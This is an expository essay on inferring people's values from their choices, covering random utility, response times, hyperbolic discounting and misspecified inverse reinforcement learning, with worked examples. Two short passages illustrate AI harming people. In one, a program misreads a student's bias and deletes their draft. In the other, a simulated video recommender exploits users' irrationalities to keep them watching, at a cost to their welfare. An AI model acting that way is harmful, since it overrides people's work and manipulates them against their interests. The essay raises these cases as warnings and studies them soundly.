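In other words, whatever deadline the observer picks, she has chosen x by then at least as often as y. The proof turns times back into gaps. Let D be the momentary utility of x minus that of y, and let v be the gap that takes exactly time t to resolve. Choices of x within time t are the occasions when D is at least v, and choices of y within time t are those when D is at most −v. So the condition states that gaps of any given size or more favour x at least as often as y. Since the average of D is

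∫₀^∞ [P(D > v) − P(D < −v)] dv,

it cannot be negative.

Suppose the woman buys 60 salads and 40 cakes in a hundred lunches. If she chooses 15 salads and 5 cakes within two seconds, 40 salads and 20 cakes within five, and more salads than cakes within every other time limit, the theorem implies that she prefers salad. If she chooses 25 cakes and 15 salads within two seconds, the theorem does not settle which she prefers, because a few strong preferences for cake might outweigh many weak ones for salad. Nor does it settle the case of the woman with the lopsided errors. Her cakes win by 0.5 and her salads by 14.5, so she would choose nine cakes slowly for every salad she chose very quickly. An observer who only counted her purchases would wrongly conclude that she prefers cake, but if he also timed them he would know that he could not tell.

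If the noise is also assumed to be symmetric, the observer can compare lunches he has never seen her choose between. Suppose she chooses soup over salad 80 per cent of the time and soup over cake 60 per cent of the time. By symmetry, the gap between soup and salad exceeds twice its average as often as it falls below zero, which is 20 per cent of the time. Those occasions are the fastest quarter of her choices of soup over salad (0.2/0.8), so the cutoff time for that quarter corresponds to twice the average gap. For soup and cake, the cutoff comes after the fastest two-thirds (0.4/0.6). If the cutoffs are four seconds for salad and three seconds for cake, the average gap between soup and salad is the smaller one, because she chooses more slowly when the gap is smaller. She therefore prefers salad to cake, although the percentages alone would suggest the opposite.

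An observer who already believes in softmax loses nothing by using the first theorem, because Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that data from softmax, and from any other symmetric model of their kind, always satisfy its condition. They also report "remarkable prediction accuracy" from their tools. The method improves on choice frequencies, but it depends on assumptions about the planner that neither choices nor response times can establish. The agent must take whatever has the higher utility at that moment, and her momentary utilities must be right on average. A woman who always took the lunch that looked worse, and hesitated when the two looked alike, would produce the same choices at the same speeds. The theorem also treats a fast choice as a sign of a large gap in value. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulsive tendencies complicate this, and temptation is an obvious case.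 Someone who grabs cake before she has thought about it chooses quickly, and the observer would take her speed as evidence that she values it highly.

### When errors cancel across people

Economists often see only the combined choices of many people, and they may hope that individual mistakes cancel out. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (Caliari and Petri, 2024) shows that the mistakes can cancel so well that the data look as if everyone has stable preferences when nobody does. In its example, diners choose between chicken, steak and frogs' legs. Half the diners in one population follow the second column of the table and half follow the third, while the other population is split evenly between the fourth and fifth columns.

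| Menu | Likes chicken best, then steak | Likes steak best, then chicken | First switcher | Second switcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, steak, frogs' legs | Chicken | Steak | Steak | Chicken |
| Chicken, steak | Chicken | Steak | Chicken | Steak |
| Chicken, frogs' legs | Chicken | Chicken | Chicken | Chicken |
| Steak, frogs' legs | Steak | Steak | Steak | Steak |

Each switcher changes between chicken and steak when frogs' legs are added to the menu, although no switcher ever eats them, so no single ranking fits a switcher's choices. Yet both populations split evenly on the first two menus and agree on the other two, so an economist who sees only the totals cannot tell the populations apart.

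A small change to this example breaks the match. If 51 per cent of the first population like chicken best and 49 per cent like steak best, at least 2 per cent of any population with the same totals must have stable preferences. Caliari and Petri prove that a population without any stable preferences can reproduce the totals exactly when the preferences in the original population are sufficiently uncorrelated. More generally, whenever softmax describes the totals, some share of the population could be irrational, and the share is larger if their irrationality is less extreme. A good fit to combined data is therefore poor evidence that any given person has a stable ranking for a policy to satisfy. Following the same diners from menu to menu would show who switches, but not whether chicken or steak is better for them.

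### Errors that repeat

Treating mistakes as random noise works worst when someone makes the same mistake every time. If the woman values salad but gives in at the counter and buys cake every day, then at an error rate of 0.1 each cake multiplies by nine the odds that she prefers cake there. After ten lunches, the odds reach about 3.5 billion to one. A softmax model does no better, because it can fit any policy that gives every action some chance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* acknowledges that when the agent does not choose as the model assumes, the recovered reward is still well defined but may not be the agent's own.

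The observer might try to guard against error by assuming that she prefers the same lunch in both situations. If she chose salad ten times in advance and cake ten times at the counter, then ten of her twenty choices must be errors, whichever lunch she prefers. This is extremely improbable at an error rate of 0.1, so he would notice that something was wrong with the model, but he couldn't tell which set of choices contained the mistakes.

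If he pools the records, his conclusion depends on when he watched. Suppose she chooses salad in nine out of ten advance orders and cake on nine out of ten visits to the counter. From 30 advance orders and 10 visits, he counts 28 salads and 12 cakes, and the softmax formula leads him to estimate that she values salad 0.85σ more than cake. From 10 advance orders and 30 visits, he counts 12 salads and 28 cakes, and he estimates that she values cake more by the same amount. Her values and her weakness are the same in both cases. If the café stopped taking advance orders, he would conclude that she had come to prefer cake.

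## Writing known biases into the model

If the woman gives in to cake in the same way every day, an observer who knows the pattern can include it in his model and correct for it. Evans and colleagues modelled two failings, temptation and false belief, and then compared their program's conclusions with those of human judges.

### Hyperbolic discounting

Suppose an agent multiplies a reward by the same factor for every step of delay. If she prefers a doughnut now to a better meal two steps later, she also prefers it when both are a hundred steps away, because the extra delay shrinks both by the same proportion. People are less consistent. In Evans and colleagues' example, someone prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. *Hyperbolic discounting* models this with a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens:

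discounted value = value / (1 + k × delay),

where k measures impatience. Let k be 1, and let a doughnut be worth 6 and a meal two steps beyond it 10.

| Steps to the doughnut | Doughnut | Meal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 10/9 = 1.11 |
| 2 | 6/3 = 2 | 10/5 = 2 |
| 0 | 6/1 = 6 | 10/3 = 3.33 |

She prefers the meal from six steps away, is indifferent at two steps, and prefers the doughnut at the door of the doughnut shop.

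Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, note that discounting by a constant factor is the only kind that never produces such reversals, and cite extensive behavioural research suggesting that the hyperbolic curve fits people better. This is good evidence for putting the curve in the model, but it does not show which of the two preferences is the mistake. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted numbers, 10 and 6, as what the agent values, which makes choosing the doughnut the mistake. Someone else could say that she also values eating soon. No record of reversals would show which view is right, so Evans and colleagues are making a normative assumption.

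### Naive and sophisticated agents

An impatient agent's behaviour also depends on whether she expects the reversal. A *naive* agent plans as if she will later weigh things as she does now. Alice, who sets out for the vegetarian café and ends up in the doughnut shop, is naive. A *sophisticated* agent predicts her own reversals. Beth knows that she would stop at the doughnut shop on the short route, so that route leads to a doughnut worth 0.86. She takes a detour instead, because it adds only two steps and leaves the meal worth 10/11 = 0.91. Without the detour, she would go straight to the nearer branch of the doughnut shop, unless the meal was so good that she could rely on walking past the shop on the short route.

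Skalse and Abate add a third type, the *resolute* agent, who sticks to her first plan even after her preferences change. They compare the three types using a gym example. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step later have a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so it beats going home, which is worth 0. Once the agent is in the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

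- The naive agent buys the membership and goes home.
- The sophisticated agent foresees this and does not buy.
- The resolute agent buys and exercises.

All three types have the same values and the same impatience, so an observer who knows that an agent discounts hyperbolically still has to find out which type she is.

### Inferring values and biases together

Evans and colleagues' program works out the values, the beliefs and the bias together. It describes an agent by the utility she attaches to each restaurant, her beliefs about which ones are open, her type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), her k and the noise in her choices. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, which lets the model represent food that is tempting at the time. The program first treats all values within a fixed range as equally likely. It then calculates how probable the observed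 walk would be for each kind of agent, and updates by Bayes' rule.

The program gives less weight to an explanation that works only for a narrow range of values. If Alice is naive, the café must attract her enough that she sets out for it, but not enough to keep her walking once she reaches the doughnut shop. With the numbers above, the meal must be worth more than 7.7 (so that a ninth of it exceeds 0.86) and less than 18 (so that a third of it is below 6). Beth's detour also passes the noodle shop, which is closed. The program infers that she likes noodles if it assumes she firmly believed the shop was open; otherwise, her walk is not evidence either way.

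In another example, the program receives data on three walks by the same agent, who eats doughnuts twice and takes the detour to the café once. The program assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, and a higher one if its prior gives less weight to very noisy choices. A model without the bias concludes that she prefers doughnuts. It has to treat the detour as noise, so its predictions of where she will eat next are very uncertain.

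A calculation (not from the paper) shows how the correction works. Suppose the woman chooses between the doughnut and the meal by softmax with σ = 1, sometimes at the door and sometimes by committing herself six steps earlier. At the door she takes the doughnut 94 per cent of the time, and in advance she picks the meal 56 per cent of the time. An observer who ignores discounting infers from the first record that the doughnut is worth 2.67 more, and from the second that the meal is worth 0.25 more. An observer who knows that k = 1 writes D for the doughnut and M for the meal, and solves

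D − M/3 = 2.667 and M/9 − D/7 = 0.254.

He assumes that each lunch has the same value at both distances, so the only solution is M = 10 and D = 6.

### How far people agreed with the program

Alice and Beth are imaginary, so they have no real preferences to check the program against. Evans and colleagues instead asked people to interpret the same walks.

In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the agent knew all about the restaurants, and saw two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. One group then saw Alice's walk and the other saw Beth's. Both groups rated four explanations from 1 to 3. The first group gave its highest ratings to the explanation that Alice gave in to temptation, and the second to the explanation that Beth avoided it. The other explanations were that the agent wanted variety, liked a long walk or simply preferred doughnuts. The earlier walks had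 made a preference for doughnuts less plausible.

The second experiment gave people much less help. They saw no earlier walks, did not know whether the agent was well informed, and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice and 40 for Beth. Evans and colleagues sorted the answers into four kinds:

- the agent did not know that the nearer doughnut shop was open;
- she wrongly thought that the noodle shop was open;
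- she preferred one doughnut shop to the other;
- she gave in to temptation or avoided it.

Few answers fell outside these. For both walks, the program and the people had the same top three of the four kinds, which shows only that they agreed on which came last. False beliefs and plain preferences scored higher than temptation, which in the program needs that narrow range of values.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54 per cent of them judged that the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the program's 0.59, but the match is weak evidence. One might expect 27 out of 50 from tossing coins. The paper gives a 95 per cent margin of 7 points, but if each person gave one yes-or-no answer, the usual formula gives about 14. Also, the 54 per cent is the share of people who chose the café, whereas the 0.59 is the probability the program gave to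 that preference. If all 50 people had thought the café 59 per cent likely and named the likelier restaurant, the share would have been 100 per cent. The result does count against the idea that people simply take the most frequent choice to be the preferred one, since nearly everyone should then have answered doughnuts.

### Why the theorem does not apply

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 allows any planner, but Evans and colleagues' program gives a probability of zero to every planner not on its list. The list includes no planner that contains a ready-made policy. It also includes none that aims at the worst option, because the noise runs only from perfect maximisation to random choice. This excludes the degenerate and reversed pairs, so the agent's behaviour can make one set of values more probable than another.

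Evans and colleagues drew the list from their knowledge of psychology and could not have inferred it from Alice's walk. The human judges may agree with the program only because they share its assumptions, like the friends who agreed about the woman's hesitation at the counter. Evans and colleagues say that they treat people as experts on each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations, and they name finding a different standard as a priority for further work. Their experiments can support only the claim that the program interprets behaviour roughly as people do.

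### When a bias reveals more than rational choice

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a well-understood bias can make an agent's values easier to infer, contrary to what one would expect. An agent's exact values often make no difference to what she does if she is rational, but they may if she is biased.

The doughnut example shows why. (These numbers are not from their paper.) Suppose the observer knows that the doughnut is worth 6 but not whether the meal is worth 7 or 10. An agent who does not discount chooses the meal at any distance in both cases, so the observer learns nothing from her choice. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 switches to the doughnut when it is two steps away if the meal is worth 10, and eleven steps away if the meal is worth 7, so the observer can infer the meal's value from the distance at which she switches. A mistake about k causes only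 a limited error here. If she switches at two steps, the meal is worth 9 with k = 0.5, 10 with k = 1 and 10.8 with k = 2.

Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated agents whose values they had chosen. They built eight kinds of irrationality, including over-optimism, an illusion of control over chance events, and several forms of short-sightedness. In twenty small random environments, a program that knew the agent's bias had to pick the agent's values from 64 possibilities. For every kind except one modelled on loss aversion, the program did better at some strength of the bias than it did with a rational agent. But they picked the best strength for each kind, and many other strengths made inference worse.

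They found the same effect in a driving simulation. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much she cared about speed. One who planned only three steps ahead merged if she cared little about speed, but drove off the road to overtake if she cared a lot. The program assigned probabilities to four possible settings of the driver's values. After watching the far-sighted driver, it gave the right setting a probability of about a quarter, no better than a guess. After watching the short-sighted one, it typically gave about a half.

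### What stays open when the bias is right

Skalse and Abate prove that someone who knows an agent's bias exactly and watches her forever can still learn too little about her values to help her overcome that bias. As with reward shaping, many reward functions fit her choices equally well, but for an agent who discounts hyperbolically, these functions may imply different best actions if she were patient.

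The gym provides an example. The second column below is not theirs.

| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefits of exercise | 30 | 0 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |

For a naive agent with k = 1, both accounts value buying at 1 more than going home, and exercising at 1 less than going home. She therefore behaves the same way on both, even if her choices are noisy. Without discounting, though, her best option on the first account is to buy and exercise, which totals 13. On the second, it is to buy and go home, which totals 1, and exercising would reduce that to 0. A friend who made her exercise would therefore help her greatly if the first account were true, but leave her slightly worse off if the second were.

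According to their theorem, this happens in nearly every environment where the agent's actions affect what comes next, as long as she and the ideal planner give different weights to a reward one step away. The theorem covers only what can be inferred from one environment, but if someone offered her the benefits without the exercise, her answer would distinguish between the two accounts.

### When the list is wrong

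Both fields covered in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assume that people maximise expected reward, which means treating a biased agent as if she had no biases. Chan and colleagues tried this by interpreting their biased agents as rational apart from noise. The inferences were sometimes less accurate than the probabilities the program started with, before it had seen any behaviour. For example, when a short-sighted agent walks to a small nearby reward because she cannot see beyond it, the program concludes that the larger reward further off is not worth much more to her. In many cases the program did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength. Assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was also better than assuming none.

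In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate. An observer who assumes softmax will find the agent's best policy, even with the wrong formula for her errors, as long as in every situation she takes each action sometimes and the best action most often. Temptation breaks this condition, because at the counter the tempted woman takes the worse lunch most often. If the observer also wants to rank all the other policies correctly, he can be wrong only about the amount of noise. The model on which she always acts optimally tolerates no error. None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what her actions lead to.

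These results require the inferred rewards to give exactly the right best policy or ranking. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate prove that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee even nearly correct values. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank every policy alike, to 1. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, the error cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, which they regard as very large.

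The earlier choice between the café and the bakery, again with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. The woman's discount factor is 0.9, salad is worth 10 and cake 6, so going to the café is better by 9 − 5.4 = 3.6. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.91 could infer that walking into the bakery is worth 915.5, eating cake there −1,000 and leaving without it −1,006. At 0.91, the bakery is worth 915.5 − 910 = 5.5 and the café 9.1, again a gap of 3.6, so these values fit her choices perfectly. But at the correct factor, the same values make the bakery worth 915.5 − 900 = 15.5 and the café only 9, so a helper would wrongly send her to the bakery.

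Such an account of someone's lunch is implausible, and limiting the size of the rewards would exclude it. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but point out that the restriction must not exclude the true rewards.

Another of their theorems concerns small errors in the observed behaviour. Someone who barely prefers salad and someone who barely prefers cake choose almost alike, so a tiny error can make an observer mistake one for the other. The distance ignores how strongly a person cares, so it counts the observer's conclusion as completely wrong, even though bringing either person the wrong lunch would do very little harm.

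Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. Their main theorem is that, under certain conditions, the average squared error in the inferred values is at most a constant times the error in the observer's model of the agent's behaviour, so a more accurate model gives a better guarantee. They also prove that, when actions vary continuously, an agent who differs only slightly from the observer's model can still mislead the observer badly. But their proof has the agent deviate at precisely the actions the observer happens to record, which they think is unlikely in practice.

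The conditions account for most of the disagreement with Skalse and Abate. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one set of values fits the data best, which excludes rivals like the bakery account above. They also assume strong log-concavity, a kind of smoothness. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads her to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where this second assumption fails. Skalse and Abate object that the first assumption is false in most real cases and that the second is hard to interpret.

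The guarantee can also be very loose. For short-sightedness, Hong and colleagues limit the error in the model to

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |b − b′| / [(1 − b)(1 − b′)],

where b and b′ are the true and assumed discount factors. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and factors of 0.8 and 0.9, this comes to 20. On the same scale, the error from predicting a coin toss when the agent always does the same thing is only 0.69.

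An observer can model an agent's bias correctly and still be wrong about which options the agent had, for example if he does not know that the café had run out of salad. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies such errors, and Skalse and Abate report that they can be catastrophic in some cases. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that eliminating either ambiguity or wrong models is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

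Hong and colleagues' experiments used narrow domains: three simulated mazes and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. In these domains, the inferred values improved as the model came closer to the agent's real behaviour. One test used recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A program that modelled them as near-perfect pilots misjudged where they were trying to land, and its error shrank as Hong and colleagues mixed more of the players' actual habits into its model. The program had to infer only one number, the position of the pad.

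Chan and colleagues used only simulated agents because they saw no way to check an inference about real people. An experimenter who asked her subjects for their reward functions would have to assume something about the biases in their answers, and if she was wrong she would never find out. The lander test avoided this problem because the game set the players' goal.

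## Learning people's mistakes where their aims are known

An observer can also learn how a player errs by watching a game with a fixed goal. If a woman enters a chess tournament, he can reasonably assume that she wants to win, and he can use a strong chess program to identify her mistakes. Perhaps she attacks too often because she overrates her chances. If she makes the same kind of mistake elsewhere, he can correct for it when he works out what else she wants. In symbols, he learns p from games where he knows both R and π, and then uses p and a new π to find a new R. Unlike Evans and colleagues, he doesn't need to list the possible biases in advance.

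### Two ways to restrict the planner

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea. They imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. The student underestimated the work, but a program that assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

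To get round Theorem 1, Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments, and add one of two further assumptions:

- the person is close to optimal; or
- the observer knows the person's reward function in some of the tasks.

Either addition excludes the reversed pair from Proposition 8. Someone who aims at the worst option is far from optimal, and in a task with a known goal the observer would see her avoid that goal.

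Their planner is an adjustable neural network that copies the structure of value iteration, a standard method for finding the best policy by repeatedly updating the value of each situation from the values of the situations it can lead to. The network is *differentiable*, so a program can calculate how a small change in the network's settings, or in the rewards it receives, would change the behaviour it predicts. The program can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the planner until its predictions match the observed behaviour, or hold the planner fixed and adjust the rewards.

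If the rewards in some tasks are known, the program learns the planner from those tasks and infers the rewards in the others. If the agent is instead assumed to be near-optimal, the program first trains the planner to imitate simulated optimal agents, and then adjusts the planner and rewards together. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Shah agreed that this is an awkward way to impose the assumption, because the strength of the assumption depends on details such as how long the training lasts.

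### What the simulations found

Shah and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents in random grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties and any move could slip sideways. They used six kinds of agent: an optimal one, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one that underestimated the risk of slipping, and an underconfident one. They tested each kind with and without softmax noise, for twelve agents in total. The program received 8,000 policies and, in the version with known rewards, the reward functions for 7,000 of them.

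Each score below is the true reward an optimal planner would collect by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. In the first two columns of scores, the network imitates an optimal agent or a softmax agent and does not adapt to the agent it observes.

| Agent | Assumes optimal | Assumes softmax | Knows some rewards | Assumes near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
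| Naive, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Overconfident, no noise | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Underconfident, noisy | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 |

Learning the planner helped on average, but the simple noise model did as well as known rewards for the noisy underconfident agent and better for the noisy overconfident one. Shah told Filan he was surprised how little the known rewards helped. Almost all of their advantage over the near-optimal assumption came from the noisy naive and noisy sophisticated agents. Across the other ten agents, the near-optimal assumption did slightly better, averaging 88.4 against 87.7 for known rewards.

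When Shah and colleagues dropped both additional assumptions and trained the planner and rewards together, the score fell to 2.6 per cent, about what random rewards would score. Yet this version best predicted what the noiseless agents would do when the walls moved. It predicted 72 per cent of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 62 per cent for the version with known rewards. Choosing the method with the best predictions would therefore have meant choosing one whose inferred values were almost worthless.

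The network also introduced errors. For the optimal agent, an exact planner scored 98.1 per cent and the network with known rewards scored 86.9 per cent. The exact planner, which ignores bias, also beat the network on every biased agent without noise, though it scored below 9 per cent on two of the noisy agents. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. However, wrong models can score fairly well on this test, because the score depends mainly on finding the most rewarding square, and a biased agent often reveals that square by going there.

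By the time of the interview, Shah mostly accepted the case for softmax models, though he still expected them to misread systematic mistakes as preferences.

### Learning from behaviour to rewards directly

Later work suggests that the network was the main obstacle in these grids. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) drop the planner and train a program to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where both are known. On the same kinds of agents and grids, their method scored close to the maximum for every agent and always matched or beat the known-rewards method.

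They also tried it on a simulated robot arm whose demonstrations were systematically wrong, circling a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal. After training on 1,280 tasks with known rewards, the program inferred rewards that took a new arm 93 per cent of the way to the goal on average, against 96 per cent with the true rewards. With standard imitation methods, the arm ended up no closer to the goal than it had started. With 80 tasks and far fewer labelled examples, the program's average fell to 50 per cent.

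The program can infer the goal from mirrored behaviour because each goal produces different behaviour. Some mistakes prevent this inference because they produce the same behaviour whatever the person values. If tests with known aims have shown that the woman at the café takes cake at the counter regardless of what is better for her, the observer can't learn her values from her choices there. This is still an improvement on counting her purchases, because the observer knows not to treat the cake as evidence.

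Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, their method infers rewards as well as the behaviour allows. The proof requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training examples, including the same relation between rewards and behaviour. The method therefore still assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes where their aims are unknown as where they are known.

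### Whether mistakes carry over

Suppose the chess player, who is overconfident at the board, takes an office job instead of training as a musician. The job is worth 4 to her, success in music is worth M, and failure is worth 0. Her true chance of success is one half, so she should choose music if M is more than 8.

If she is as overconfident about careers as she is at chess, she might put her chance of success at 0.8. She still took the office job, so 0.8M must be less than 4, and M less than 5. The observer concludes that she chose well. But someone who is overconfident at chess can be underconfident about careers. If she put her chance of success at 0.2, her choice shows only that M is less than 20. Success could then be worth 15 to her, which would make training worth 7.5 and the office job a mistake. In that case, an adviser who judged her confidence by her chess would wrongly tell her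 to keep the office job.

Her games cannot rule out the second account, because it matches the first on every game. A planner could even play chess exactly as she does and, away from the board, return her actual choices whatever she values. This planner fits everything the observer knows about her chess but leaves her values in the rest of her life completely open, as in Theorem 1.

Shah and colleagues call the assumption that a person has the same bias across tasks "very strong", and expect people to use different rules of thumb in different domains. Shah told Filan that he could not formally state what it means to use the "same" planner, since a planner with separate rules for each environment is technically a single planner. In practice he relied on neural networks' tendency to find simple patterns, which he compared to assuming that the sun will rise tomorrow. Unlike a mistake about the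 sun, a mistake about the chess player's planner may never be discovered, because her later career choices may fit both accounts equally well.

Assuming that a person's competence carries over from one setting to another can be as misleading as assuming that a bias does. Shah had used eating cake as an example of a short-term preference that a person might not endorse on reflection. Filan defended eating cake, and added that a machine would also see the person put on a seat belt, which shows that she cares about her life. Shah replied that a machine that assumed she made no mistakes would infer that she minds dying in a crash but does not mind dying from the effects of eating cake. If she plans well about seat belts but badly about cake, a machine that assumes the same planner for both will reach the same wrong conclusion.

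An observer who knows people's aims in several tasks can test whether their mistakes carry over from one to another. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) did this with seven people in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Each person pursued five reward functions on a grid, both by steering with deliberately slippery controls and by choosing between pairs of routes. Ghosal and colleagues estimated each person's noise level from four of the reward functions and used it to infer the fifth. This worked better than a standard noise level when people steered, but made little difference when they chose between routes, because they chose almost perfectly. The same people therefore had to be modelled with different noise levels for steering and for choosing routes, even though their aims were the same.

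In their simulations, the noise level fitted to a short-sighted agent stayed nearly constant across reward functions, but the level fitted to an over-optimistic agent varied widely and did not improve the inference. The over-optimistic agent used the same planner every time, but in their model it exaggerates the chance of an outcome more when the outcome is better, so its errors change with the rewards. An observer can therefore be right that an agent's planner stays the same across reward functions, but wrong to reuse a noise level fitted under one of them.

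Evidence of this kind can make the assumption more plausible. If the woman is overconfident at chess, at bridge and when she bets on her own quiz scores, an observer has some reason to suspect that she is overconfident about careers too. But the observer can't test the career choice itself in this way without first knowing what she wants from a career.

### How the observer knows the first aims

A chess player in a tournament almost certainly wants to win, but someone playing her nephew may want a long game or a narrow defeat. An observer who assumes that she wants to win will mistake the moves she makes out of kindness for errors. He will then assume the same weakness when he interprets everything else she does.

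Experimenters try to control what people are aiming for by instructing or paying them. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one can "incept" a reward function into a person's head. They report that this kind of calibration has worked in a driving simulator, but expect it to be difficult in other settings. A participant who has been told what to aim for may also want to finish early or impress the experimenter.

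Paying someone to do a task adds a reason to the ones she already has. Suppose she earns £1 for each correct sum and stops after thirty of fifty. Stopping was a mistake if money is her only aim, but it may have been the right choice if she also values her afternoon. Larger payments make her other motives matter less, but they do not show what those motives were. Also, £20 may be worth less than twice as much to her as £10. Filan describes a solution to this second problem from economics, which is to pay in lottery tickets. Two tickets double her chance of the prize, so they are worth twice as much as one to someone who maximises expected utility. But this works only if she handles probabilities rationally, which the Allais paradox gives reason to doubt.

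The known aims are therefore themselves normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare such assumptions to the labels in a machine-learning data set. One of their examples is that someone red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Few people would dispute that label, or the claim that a tournament player wants to win. In such cases, the assumption about aims is much easier to defend than the assumption that the player's mistakes carry over.

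### Knowing the mistakes before the values

Gorman and Armstrong restate the sceptical argument in terms of information. If H is entropy, the observer's uncertainty measured in bits, then

H(R, p) > H(π).

In the counting example with two lunches, the observer starts with 1,024 equally likely planner-reward pairs, which is 10 bits of uncertainty. There are four equally likely policies, so seeing the woman's policy removes 2 bits. Identifying the pair takes another 8 bits of information, which must come from something other than her behaviour.

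The inequality alone does not show that her values are left open, because it would hold even if the observer already knew them. If he had known from the start that salad was better for her in both situations, there would still be 256 possible planners, so the pair would carry 8 bits and the policy 2. Theorem 1 is more informative because it establishes that the policy excludes no reward function.

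Gorman and Armstrong assume that R can be inferred from p and π together, apart from preferences that could never affect what anyone does. The chess method depends on the same step. But they advise against learning biases first and deducing values afterwards, because if the process stops halfway, the system will have learned how people go wrong but not what they want. A café owner who knows only that the woman cannot resist whatever is beside the till can sell her anything by putting it there, whereas an owner who knows only that she likes salad has to offer her salad to make money.

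They illustrate the danger with a simulated system that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and tries to get her to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that may match her preferences and five that exploit her irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers. If Δ_R and Δ_p are the distances between the video and the user on these two sets of features, then

P(she watches to the end) = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²),

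and watching is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to her, compared with 0 for doing something else. Take two videos with invented scores:

| Video | Δ_R² | Δ_p² | Chance she finishes it | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 5 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.78 | −5 |

In the simulation, a system that knew everything about its users got them to finish about 77 per cent of its videos and left them worse off by about 2.4 a day on the simulation's scale. Of the systems built to maximise viewing, the one that at first knew only users' preferences did the least harm, but it did more as it learned their weaknesses. Another, which at first knew only their irrationalities, started by exploiting those as far as it could and did less harm as it learned what users liked.

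This gives the worry only limited support. Preferences and irrationalities equally influence whether a user keeps watching, but Gorman and Armstrong stipulate that only preferences count towards her welfare, so it is unsurprising that knowledge of irrationalities does more harm. The effect on users also depends heavily on the system's goal. When Gorman and Armstrong had a system always pick the video the user would most prefer, users finished only about 46 per cent of its choices but gained about 3 a day. That system had exactly the same information about them as the one under which they lost 2.4.

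## Welfare economics without a theory of mistakes

Workplace pensions show how hard it can be to act on what people want without knowing how they go wrong. Some employers enrol new staff only if they ask to join (opt-in), while others enrol everyone who does not refuse (opt-out). Employees can join or stay out under either policy, with at most a form to fill in, but far more join under opt-out. An employer can't tell which policy suits the staff by counting enrolments, because the count depends on the policy. Employees may dislike forms, put off the decision or take the default as advice, and each explanation implies something different about what they want. Several economists have therefore tried to draw conclusions about people's welfare without first settling why their choices conflict.

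### Respecting choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that x is better for someone than y only if she never chooses y when x is available. Let C(X, d) be the options she is willing to choose from menu X under circumstances d. Then x is better than y, written x P* y, if and only if

y is not in C(X, d) for any X that contains both x and y, and any d.

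Bernheim and Rangel call d an *ancillary condition*, meaning a feature of the situation, such as which option is the default, that may change what she chooses but that a planner treats as irrelevant to what is good for her. When her choices are fully consistent, the rule gives the same ranking as ordinary revealed preference.

By this rule, an employee who makes the same choice about the pension under both policies is better off with that choice. If she does whatever the default is, the rule does not rank joining and staying out. It also does not rank salad and cake for the woman who orders salad in advance and takes cake at the counter. Some people trust the earlier choice because it is made away from temptation, while others trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel discuss such reversals and take neither side.

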